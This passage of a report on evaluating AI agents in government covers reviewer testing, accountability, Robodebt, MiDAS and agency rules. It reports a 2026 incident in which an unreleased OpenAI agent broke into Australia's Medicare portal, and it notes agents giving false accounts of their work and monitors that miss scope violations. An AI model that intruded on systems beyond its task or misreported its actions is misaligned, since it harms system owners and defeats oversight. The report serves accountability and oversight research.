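- the time they spend on each case, including how many they approve within a few seconds
- how detection changes over a shift and over several months, as a sign of fatigue or complacency

A short test full of errors would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes, because someone who finds one in every fifth case will stay alert. Planting errors in about 1% of cases over a longer period is better. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors planted in 10,000 cases, the detection rate is 60%, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Comparisons within the test are less certain. If reviewers catch 18 of 25 errors in the first hour of a shift and 12 of 25 in the last, fatigue is a plausible explanation, but chance could also produce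 a gap that large.

Planted errors also help the office interpret how often officers overrule the agent. Suppose they correct 100 of 10,000 live awards. This could mean that the agent is very accurate or that the officers are barely checking. If they catch 80% of the planted errors, the agent probably made about 125 errors in the live awards, of which 25 reached claimants. If they catch only 20%, it probably made about 500, of which 400 reached claimants. These estimates assume that the corrections were right and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

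If officers miss too many errors, the office can change the review and run the test again. It could give officers more time, or have them reach their own conclusion before they see the agent's. Adding a second reviewer is expensive and may help less than expected. If each officer independently missed 40% of errors, two together would miss only 16%, but the real figure may be higher because both may overlook the same plausible but wrong letter. If no change lowers the miss rate enough, the office should take the task away from the agent, since an officer kept on to approve its work would mainly be there to take the blame.

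## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Suppose the housing office's agent attributes another person's wages to a claimant and cuts her support by £90 a week, and an officer approves the letter after a few seconds. Disciplining the officer would not show where the wages came from, help the claimant pay her rent, or stop the agent from repeating the mistake on the next claim.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

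Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify their conduct and may face consequences. The forum, which can be a manager, a court, an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee, can ask questions and pass judgement.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning. An office that publishes a long description of its agent is being transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question it about the agent and act on a bad answer. The table applies each part of the definition to the £90 cut:

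| Part | In the housing case | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The housing office, and the director who approved the agent | The office, the supplier and the officer each point to one of the others |
| Forum | An independent appeal tribunal | The claimant can complain only to the team that sent the letter |
| Explanation | Which record the agent opened, and why it treated the wages as hers | "The system calculated your award" |
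| Questions | The tribunal can ask for the log and question staff | The supplier treats the log as confidential |
| Judgement | The tribunal rules that the cut was wrong | The office repays her quietly and the case closes |
| Consequences | The office repays her, fixes the agent, and may have to stop using it | Nothing changes for the next claimant |

A tribunal can usually rule only on the award in front of it. It can restore the £90 but can't decide whether the office should have bought the agent. That question is for councillors or legislators, who rarely see individual letters. The office may therefore answer to the tribunal for its mistakes and to councillors or legislators for its policy, without anyone noticing that the policy is causing the mistakes.

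### How everyone can escape the blame, or one person get all of it

Several people contributed to the £90 cut. The supplier's engineer wrote a rule that matched wage records by surname and date of birth. An IT manager gave the agent access to every record in the database. The director approved the agent after seeing a score of 94%, and the officer approved the letter. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands.

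Bovens writes that a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. The organisation is the best target for the claimant, because she can't be expected to find out who wrote a matching rule. To prevent a repeat, the agency must also be able to trace individual contributions, since retraining the officer would leave the rule in place.

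A second difficulty is that perhaps nobody could have predicted what the agent did. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that when a machine learns its behaviour, its makers and operators may have too little control over it to be fairly blamed. This is a better argument against punishing people than against requiring them to explain and repair the harm. The office could have known that an agent searching a large database would sometimes confuse people, even if it could not have known that the agent would confuse these two claimants, so people can reasonably ask what it did to prevent that kind of error. The claimant still needs her money even if the agent does something truly novel and perhaps nobody deserves punishment.

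The opposite failure is to put all the blame on the operator closest to the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, although they had had little practice in flying by hand after years of flying with automation.

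A housing officer with three minutes per letter is in a similar position, and experiments on reviewers suggest that she would miss many plausible errors even if she were conscientious. An evaluator can check the office's incident records to see how it responds to errors. If the office usually retrains or disciplines an officer and never changes the agent's instructions or permissions, the officers are probably taking the blame for faults in the system.

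### Robodebt: correct arithmetic, unlawful debts

Two older systems show how these failures work on a large scale, though both followed fixed rules and so were not agents. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to claim back welfare payments. The records showed a person's yearly earnings, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The scheme often estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the yearly figure by 26.

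Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, so it looked as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and hidden it while on benefits. The government claimed a debt unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

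The 2023 royal commission found that this use of averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, as IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement with the victims, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

An accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. If testers had calculated the expected answers with the same formula, the system would have scored 100%, because its arithmetic was right. Testers who used real payslips would have found many of the false debts, but they would not have learned that the department had no legal basis for treating an average as proof, or that it had left people on low incomes to disprove its claims.

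Accountability failed even though the tribunal that heard welfare appeals was doing its job. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department generally accepted these rulings in individual cases without appealing, but kept the scheme running for everyone else. The rulings were not public, so other recipients could not rely on them, and only the few who had appealed benefited.

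Responsibility was also spread across many people. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the proposed averaging did not fit the legislation, but the scheme went ahead under several ministers and two departments. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The government agreed to pay victims A$112 million in the first settlement and a further A$475 million in 2025, ten years after the scheme began. The royal commission heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

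The royal commission also recommended clear ways to seek a review and explanations in plain language. Agencies have been slow to provide the information people would need to question an automated system, including whether one is in use. According to IDM, a later official review placed no agency in its "better practice" category, citing a lack of published guidelines, policies or procedures. Four agencies acknowledged that they used automated decision-making, and outside evidence suggested that two more did.

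### MiDAS: fraud findings by default

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. It sometimes averaged claimants' earnings over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a full year, and treated a difference between the average and what they had reported as a sign of fraud. It then sent them a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they didn't reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, and the state could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

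The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings the computer made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which a person took some part. Having a person involved was therefore not enough to make the findings reliable, though the figures don't measure how much human review helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

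Unlike in the Robodebt case, a fairly ordinary accuracy test would have exposed much of this if it had compared the system's findings with those of experienced investigators. MiDAS might have scored well on a narrower test of whether it could spot mismatched records, because many of the mismatches were real. But fraud also requires intent, which a mismatch can't establish.

A perfect accuracy score would still not have measured how the agency treated the people it accused. Even someone who had committed fraud was entitled to know the accusation and answer it before the state took her wages. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to a fair process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about seven years after it had stopped the automated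 findings.

### The agent that nobody in the agency had approved

In both of those cases, the public knew which government had used the system. An incident in 2026 was more complicated because Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had not deployed, bought or authorised the agent involved. The agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

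OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents the government tabled in parliament, dates this to the early morning of 19 June in Australia, or 18 June in the United States. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

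OpenAI told the agency by email that the agent had got in by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, taken passwords, deleted anything or kept its access.

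OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. This is how long each stage took:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to a staff member at the agency seeing it | Nearly 36 hours |
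| From the email to confirming the weakness | Five days |
| From the email to telling the Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | Nine days |

The first two stages took 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the Prime Minister's office learning of it. Checking its inbox more often and passing the news on faster would have saved the agency nine days at most. To save more, it would have had to detect the agent on its own. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

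That hearing met most of the requirements of Bovens's definition, with OpenAI as the actor and a parliamentary committee as the forum. Kwon apologised and explained that the company had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone. When members asked why the company hadn't contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and said it had reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

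The consequences have been weaker. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they failed to take reasonable steps to stop. This would partly address the problem of unforeseeable actions, because liability would depend on the company's precautions rather than on whether anyone expected the particular attack.

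Some coverage made the review sound more decisive than it was. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says in its headline that Australia is set to "require" incident reporting, but the recommendation it quotes is only that the government "consider" this. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government has separately announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting quickly, and it expects to put its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

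Services Australia also had something to explain, because government systems had not detected the breach. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings. The defence minister said the full report shows that Australia has very good protections, which is hard to reconcile with a breach that officials learned about from the agent's owner. Albanese suggested that national security prevented publication. A detailed account could help attackers, but a parliamentary committee could examine the findings in private, as committees do with other sensitive material.

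Benchmarks were irrelevant to the agency because it had no agents of its own to test. An agency that runs no agents still needs logs that would reveal one on its systems, and a warnings inbox that someone reads every day, including weekends.

### Rehearsing the answer

When the agent does belong to the agency, staff can rehearse an investigation before anything goes wrong. The housing office could draw 50 of the agent's past actions at random and give them to staff who had no part in the cases. For each action, they would try to do the following:

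| Task | What counts as success | What to time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct it | Staff can show what the agent read, what it changed, and in what order | From the request to a complete account |
| Name who authorised it | The person they name agrees that it was their decision | From the request to that confirmation |
| Reverse it | Every affected record and payment is correct again | From the decision to reverse it to the last correction |
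| Tell the person affected | She understands what happened and how to challenge it | From discovering the error to her receiving the explanation |
| Provide redress | She gets back what she lost | From discovering the error to the payment |

To reconstruct the £90 cut, staff would need the wage record as it stood on the day, because the database may have changed since. They would also need the model version, the agent's instructions, the results its tools returned, and any approval. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for these records because it may take different steps. Asking the agent what it did is worse, since some agents in the Singapore–Korea tests gave false accounts of their work.

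Staff should identify by name who approved the agent's mandate, its account settings, and the letter itself, if anyone approved it. A job title is not enough if the post is vacant. The evaluator can ask three people separately who authorised this kind of action. If they give three different names, the office lacks a shared understanding of who is responsible, even if its policy documents assign that responsibility.

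The office should practise reversals in a copy of its systems so that no real claimant is affected. A wrong income figure may have reached the payment system, the debt team and the council's tax records, and correcting it in one place may leave the others unchanged. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a landlord a letter about a tenant's finances. Any action that the office can't fully reverse in these trials is a good candidate for approval by an officer before it takes effect.

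The office could test the explanation by asking a few claimants to read it and describe what went wrong and what they could do next. Redress should cover the consequences of the error as well as the missing support. If the error left the claimant short on rent and she paid a £35 late fee, she is still £35 worse off after the office restores her award.

The office should follow each case to the end, because an agent that does fairly well on each of the five tasks can still often fail at least one of them. If the agent succeeds at each task in 90% of cases and the failures are unrelated, it completes all five in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). With 50 cases, a 90% success rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

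The speed of these steps matters less than how soon someone notices the error. If the agent makes the same mistake on eight claims each working day, the number of people affected is:

people affected = errors per day × (days to notice + days to stop the agent)

If the office takes 30 days to notice and two to stop the agent, 256 people are affected. Noticing within five days would reduce this to 56. Most of those affected will never complain, because a claimant who has no reason to doubt the office may accept a lower award. The rehearsal should therefore include a search for every other case with the same fault. Robodebt's tribunal rulings helped so few people because the department corrected the cases it lost without looking for others like them.

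The office also has to decide how quickly it must correct errors. There is no obvious universal standard, but the office can set deadlines based on the likely harm. A misspelled name can wait. An error that affects someone's ability to pay rent is more urgent, because correcting it before the rent is due prevents most of the damage, while a correction three weeks later may come after an eviction notice.

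### What the contract has to secure

Much of the evidence for these tests may be on the supplier's computers. If the contract doesn't give the office a right to the logs, both the rehearsal and a real investigation will fail at the first step. The office needs complete trajectories in a format it can read without the supplier's software, for at least as long as a claimant has to appeal. It also needs the right to show them to a tribunal, an auditor and the claimant. A supplier may have a fair claim to keep its model's inner workings secret, but it shouldn't be able to withhold the record of what its agent did with someone's file.

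The contract should require the supplier to give notice before it changes the model or its instructions, so that the office can repeat its tests, and to keep the old version available for a while in case the new one fails them. It should also require the supplier to report incidents to a named contact within a fixed number of hours, with whatever it knows at the time. OpenAI waited at least 29 days because it wanted more facts, and Kwon later told the hearing that partial information would have been better.

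Many suppliers build their agents on another company's model. The office's contract is then with the supplier, and the model's developer owes the office nothing directly. The supplier has to obtain the same rights from the developer, or the investigation will be limited to what the supplier knows.

Contracts often limit how much a supplier has to pay. Suppose the 256 claimants lost £600 each, or £153,600 in total, and the supplier's liability is capped at its annual fee of £100,000. Even if the supplier was entirely at fault, the office would have to pay the other £53,600. This is an argument for a higher cap, or a separate cap for harm to the public. Whatever the cap, the office should pay the claimants first and then recover the money from the supplier. The claimants had no say in choosing the supplier and shouldn't have to wait for the office and the supplier to settle their dispute.

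A small council may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large technology company. Several councils could buy together, or use a standard contract negotiated by central government. If a supplier still refuses to provide logs, the office can restrict the agent to tasks where an error would do little harm. No contract would have helped with the Medicare portal, because Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer in that case. An agency can rely only on its own defences and the general law when it has no contract covering the agent.

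### Is a named official only a symbol?

Governments often respond to the problem of many hands by naming one responsible person, and Australia now requires a human to be accountable for each agent. Critics can fairly object that the named person may have little control over the agent. Suppose the housing office names its deputy director. She didn't choose the supplier, can't read the logs, has no budget for testing, and learns about changes to the model from a newsletter. When the agent fails, she will apologise to the council and perhaps resign. Like the benefits officer, she would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

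Naming an official still helps the claimant and the tribunal know where to start, and the supplier and the IT department can no longer pass questions back and forth indefinitely. The deputy director also has a strong personal reason to ask for the logs and the budget, or to refuse the role until she gets them. That works only if she can refuse without damaging her career, which is far from certain when the department's leaders have already announced the project.

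Control is easier to test than responsibility. The evaluator can ask the deputy director to suspend the agent during a rehearsal and time how long it takes. She has power over the agent if she can suspend it within ten minutes. At the error rate above, the agent will make 16 more errors if she has to file a request and wait two days for the supplier. The evaluator can also check whether she sees incident reports before the press does, whether changes to the agent's permissions need her approval, and whether she has ever rejected one. An official who has approved every request may have received only good ones, but it is worth asking her to explain a few of her approvals.

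Control isn't enough either. Robodebt's senior officials had the power to stop the scheme, and the government had legal advice that should have worried them, but no forum could force them to act on it. A named official therefore needs someone outside her chain of command, such as an auditor or an ombudsman, who can demand the records and order changes. Her accountability also shouldn't replace the agency's. The claimant should get her £90 a week back whether or not anyone proves that the deputy director did something wrong.

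## What do governments now require agencies to assess?

A named official can press harder for logs, tests and a budget when a rule requires the agency to have them. Several governments have set out what agencies should check before and after introducing AI, and in 2026 Australia and Singapore did so for AI agents in particular. Most of these documents call for measuring how well a system performs its task. Beyond task performance, they mainly call for arrangements, such as naming a responsible person, and rarely for checks on whether those arrangements work.

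### What Australian agencies must measure, and what they must arrange

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which is probably the most detailed instrument on agents in government. Its eight statements on agents, AGT.1 to AGT.8, range from governance and design to evaluation and monitoring. Each statement contains criteria that agencies "must" or "should" meet and lists what each criterion covers.

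DTA's statement on evaluation, AGT.6, requires agencies to measure how often each agent completes its tasks, whether it picks the right tools and gives them accurate inputs, and how well it stores and retrieves information. One suggested method is to write test cases with known answers and calculate the agent's accuracy, as the housing office did with its 500 claims. Agencies must also test how the agent copes with unexpected inputs, whether its decisions are traceable, and whether it keeps within its constraints and access controls. They must review and re-validate the agent periodically.

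This goes further than a task benchmark, because an office that followed AGT.6 carefully would have a good chance of noticing if its agent issued refunds it should only prepare. But the office could meet every criterion without learning whether claimants get their money sooner, whether officers catch the agent's mistakes, or whether anyone can reverse a wrong award.

DTA covers some of these matters in other statements, as things agencies must set up. AGT.1 requires agencies to make a person accountable for agents' decisions and to keep a human in the loop or on the loop. AGT.3 requires agencies to define goals and success criteria, put tasks in a logical order, and give each agent its own identity with only the access it needs. Agencies must also set technical requirements for kill switches, which shut an agent down in an emergency. The housing office could do all of this by naming its deputy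 director as the accountable person, adding an approval button and installing a switch, without testing how many wrong letters the officer approves or how long the deputy director takes to use the switch.

Of everything in the addendum, the success criteria come closest to measuring the whole workflow. The office could choose the time from application to first correct payment, but it could also choose the number of letters drafted per hour, and it doesn't need a baseline for either. DTA asks agencies to monitor speed, but this mostly means latency, the delay before a computer system responds, and halving that delay might shorten a claimant's six-week wait by a few seconds.

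The monitoring statement, AGT.8, covers authority more fully. Agencies must continuously monitor their agents, and DTA suggests checking that each agent follows its rules and "acts only within its permitted scope". It also suggests watching the sequence of actions, unauthorised tool use, and changes in what the agent is authorised to do. DTA therefore wants agencies to look for scope violations both before and after launch.

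This has two weaknesses. First, the list of things to monitor begins with "may include", so an agency could watch its agents' computing costs and error messages, ignore their scope, and still claim to comply. Second, DTA tends to treat an agent's scope and its permissions as the same thing. Its example is an agent barred from deleting emails or audit logs, which agencies should monitor to ensure it stays within its "designated permissions". The refund agent's account permits it to issue refunds, so software that compared its actions with its account settings would report nothing wrong. The office would catch the violation only if it had also written a rule for the monitor requiring an officer to issue refunds.

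AGT.8 includes no check on how well reviewers perform, how long claimants wait, or whether people who complain get redress. Agencies may have duties on these points under the older technical standard and the government-wide AI policy that the addendum supplements, both of which still apply.

DTA also suggests recording an agent's reasoning by having the model "think step-by-step" and keeping the text. That text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the Singapore–Korea and AISI tests showed that written reasoning can contradict or leave out what an agent does. A log of what the agent opened, changed and sent is more reliable, and DTA asks for such records too.

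The firmest condition in the addendum is in AGT.4, where DTA forbids agencies to go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data is good enough for the agent's level of autonomy. A housing office whose income database is often a month out of date could let an agent draft letters for a caseworker to correct, but it might have to fix the database before letting the agent send them itself.

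It is unclear how far the addendum binds agencies, although it repeatedly uses the word "must". DTA calls it "best practice guidance" that agencies are "expected to apply". When DTA introduced the underlying standard, it only "encouraged" agencies to start using it, according to IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework*. The statements on evaluation and monitoring set no penalty for agencies that ignore them and don't provide for an outside auditor to check compliance.

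When DTA (2026) announced the addendum, Lucy Poole, a deputy chief executive of the agency, said agents might, for example, gather data for a compliance review or collect the information staff need to approve an application. Both tasks are preparatory, and a person still makes the decision. The addendum also covers agents that make decisions themselves, but it does not mention testing human review, an omission that matters more for these agents.

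### Singapore's attempt to audit the reviewers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), goes further on human review. It is written for any organisation that uses agents, public or private. The first version, from January 2026, recommended regular audits of whether human oversight stays effective. IMDA added specific indicators in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

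One indicator is the override rate, or how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean they are approving everything. Another is how long they take to respond, because very quick approvals may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

An office could easily calculate these figures from its existing records, but none of them measures how many errors reviewers catch. An accurate agent would also have a low override rate. Comparing reviewers can make the wrong person look like the problem. If nine officers approve nearly everything and the tenth changes 5% of awards, the tenth is the outlier, although she may be the only one reading the files. Planting errors would show how many each reviewer catches, and the framework's indicators could help the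 office decide where to plant them.

IMDA is also more precise than DTA about authority. A person should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than she has, and the organisation should record each delegation. The agent's authorisations should normally expire, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. Before launch, organisations should test whether the agent follows their procedures and asks for human approval when it should. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. That would prevent the housing agent from treating an officer's out-of-office message as permission to issue a refund.

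Where possible, IMDA prefers to have software enforce an agent's limits rather than rely on the agent's instructions. Its example is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and the maximum it may transfer. Hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow. This is the company's account, but it shows how a manager's decision about authority can become a technical permission that lasts for one task.

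In another of IMDA's examples, Google and three Singapore agencies, including IMDA, tested agents that operate a web browser on tasks that included helping people apply for social assistance. The testers gave the agent personal details that the application did not need, to see whether it would leave them out. It included them in a significant number of cases, though IMDA gives no percentage. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had as required. A grader that checked only whether the form was complete would have passed these applications.

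The framework recommends testing "entire agent workflows", by which IMDA means the agent's own chain of reasoning and tool use. The housing office also needs to assess the landlord's reply, the reviewer's queue and the call centre, which this definition leaves out. A case study from the company Cyber Sierra, whose agent answers security questionnaires, shows the difference. The company reports that work that took over 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. IMDA's summary doesn't include the time people spend checking the answers, or whether the bank that used the agent finished its reviews any sooner.

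Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes compliance with the framework as voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Rules that depend on what is at stake

The United States, Canada and the European Union have binding rules for AI or automated systems, though these are not specific to agents. The rules apply only when a system affects people seriously enough, so an agency first has to work out whether its system is covered.

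In the United States, the main instrument is M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuous monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, according to the National Law Review. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) adds that the tests must reflect real-world conditions and that the impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit. Someone in the agency who is independent of the project must review the assessment.

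A housing agency that took the memorandum's requirements seriously would learn a good deal about its agent, because it would have to state the benefit it expected and could then compare the results with that. But the memorandum applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects, a test that critics have called too narrow.

A pilot may be exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible, as Mondaq explains. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An agency's first use of an agent is likely to be a pilot, and the people in it can lose their support just as easily as anyone else. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations. The agency must publish each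 waiver and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, so outsiders can see which agencies have waived requirements.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which dates from 2019, covers systems that assist human judgement as well as those that replace it. An agent that only prepares files for an officer is therefore more likely to fall under the Canadian rules than the American ones. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also test for bias before launch, monitor outcomes, and tell people how to challenge a decision. Unusually, they must publish information on how effectively and efficiently the system meets the programme's objectives. The number of letters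 drafted, for example, would be a poor measure of whether a programme helps people pay their rent.

In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits are on the high-risk list. The assessment has to describe:

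- the process in which the body will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The body must then report the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market. The assessment covers workflow and accountability better than most technical standards do, but it consists of descriptions written before anyone has used the system. A housing office could accurately describe a complaints procedure that later takes nine months to restore a claimant's rent payments. The office must update its description if the procedure changes, but Article 27 doesn't require it to measure how well the procedure works.

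These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

The AI Act also has an exemption that resembles the gap in the American rules. A system on the high-risk list may be exempt from the duties if it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision. An agent that summarises files could appear to qualify, although its choice of facts may well influence the officer. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and an agent that assesses someone's finances may be doing that. To rely on the exemption, an office would need evidence that different summaries of the same file lead officers to the same decision.

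### Guidance for everyone else

American guidance on agents mostly covers particular aspects of their use. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published advice on adopting agents carefully. Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) calls it the first federal guidance specifically on the cybersecurity risks of agents. In February 2026 NIST, the government's standards institute, started an agent standards initiative, which includes work on how to identify an agent and establish what it may do. NIST's guidance generally binds agencies only if OMB or a law adopts it.

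The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) may be more useful for investigating mistakes, because it explains when an AI system's inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. If an agent's log is a record, the agency can't simply delete it, and an investigator may be able to use it to reconstruct a wrong decision. The guidance covers only record keeping and gives no standard for judging what the log contains.

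One recent American rule strengthens the role of benchmarks. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to obtain documents from suppliers that include the AI's benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The documents must also explain how the supplier reduces risks. The scores are useful, but an agency that treats them as proof of quality would be relying on tests that may have faulty answer keys and probably don't resemble its work.

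The UK relies heavily on guidance. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. The Magenta Book, the government's evaluation manual, has an annex on measuring the impact of AI that covers comparison groups and randomised trials. Of all these instruments, the annex is the most directly useful for separating an AI system's effect from other changes. However, a department can still publish a trial without a comparison group, as the Government Digital Service did with Copilot.

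OMB's memoranda do not cover state and local agencies in the United States. For these agencies, *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles for building agents: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published the playbook in August. It is intended mainly for people who build agents for non-experts, including those who assemble them from existing products, rather than for organisations that buy a standard chatbot for all their staff.

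Cressman accepts that small teams may be unable to meet every goal. She asks them to focus on what matters most for their agent's risks, record what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. This seems sensible for a council with no evaluation staff. An auditor could also use the record a year later to check whether the council had closed any of the gaps.

The table compares the main instruments on the four questions that an agency needs to answer:

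| Instrument | Task performance | Workflow | Authority | Accountability | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's addendum | Measure success rates, tool use and memory | Define goals and success criteria, with no baseline | Test that agents keep to their constraints | Name an accountable person and arrange human oversight | Guidance that agencies are "expected to apply" |
| Singapore's framework | Test accuracy repeatedly on varied data | Test the agent's own chain of steps | Record delegations and test compliance with procedures | Allocate responsibilities and audit human approval | Voluntary |
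| US memorandum M-25-21 | Test in realistic conditions before deployment | State the expected benefit and monitor the system | Human oversight, with nothing specific to agents | Independent internal review and appeals | Yes, for high-impact federal uses, with waivers |
| Canada's directive | Test before launch, including for bias | Publish results against the programme's objectives | A person decides at the top two levels | Explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them | Yes, for most federal departments |
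| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Covered by other articles | Describe the process that will use the system | Describe human oversight | Describe governance and complaint arrangements | Yes, from December 2027 for benefits |
| UK playbook and Magenta Book annex | Advice on testing | Advice on measuring impact | Keep meaningful human control | Advice on governance | No |
| Urban Institute playbook | Measure success | Define a clear purpose | Provide oversight and minimise known risks | Name an owner and keep an audit trail | No |

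The binding rules contain little about agents, and the detailed advice on agents is voluntary or nearly so. A housing office could use Canada's directive to assess the programme's results, Singapore's framework to assess delegation and human approval, and Australia's addendum for technical tests. It would still need its own tests of how many errors officers catch and how long a claimant waits for redress.

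Governments are aware that their rules are incomplete. In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) argues that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. The group's members are officials from several countries, writing in their own names rather than the OECD's. It has only just begun its work, and its September statement creates no duties. Few countries in the OECD's data measure the impact of government AI, so any common standard the group proposed would have little existing practice to build on.

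### Do agencies follow the rules they have?

M-25-21 gave American agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

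Some agencies had reclassified systems so that they no longer counted as high-impact. Some of these changes may have been right, because an agency can easily label a harmless tool too cautiously at first. But reclassification is also the easiest way to comply, because it removes the duty without any testing. An outside reviewer could check a sample of the reclassified systems to see whether the systems themselves had changed or only their labels.

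Even for the agencies that met the deadline, compliance is self-reported. Their reports show that they believe they have the required documents and procedures, but not whether their tests were any good. Brookings also found gaps in the federal inventory's information on risk management, which is another reason for doubt.

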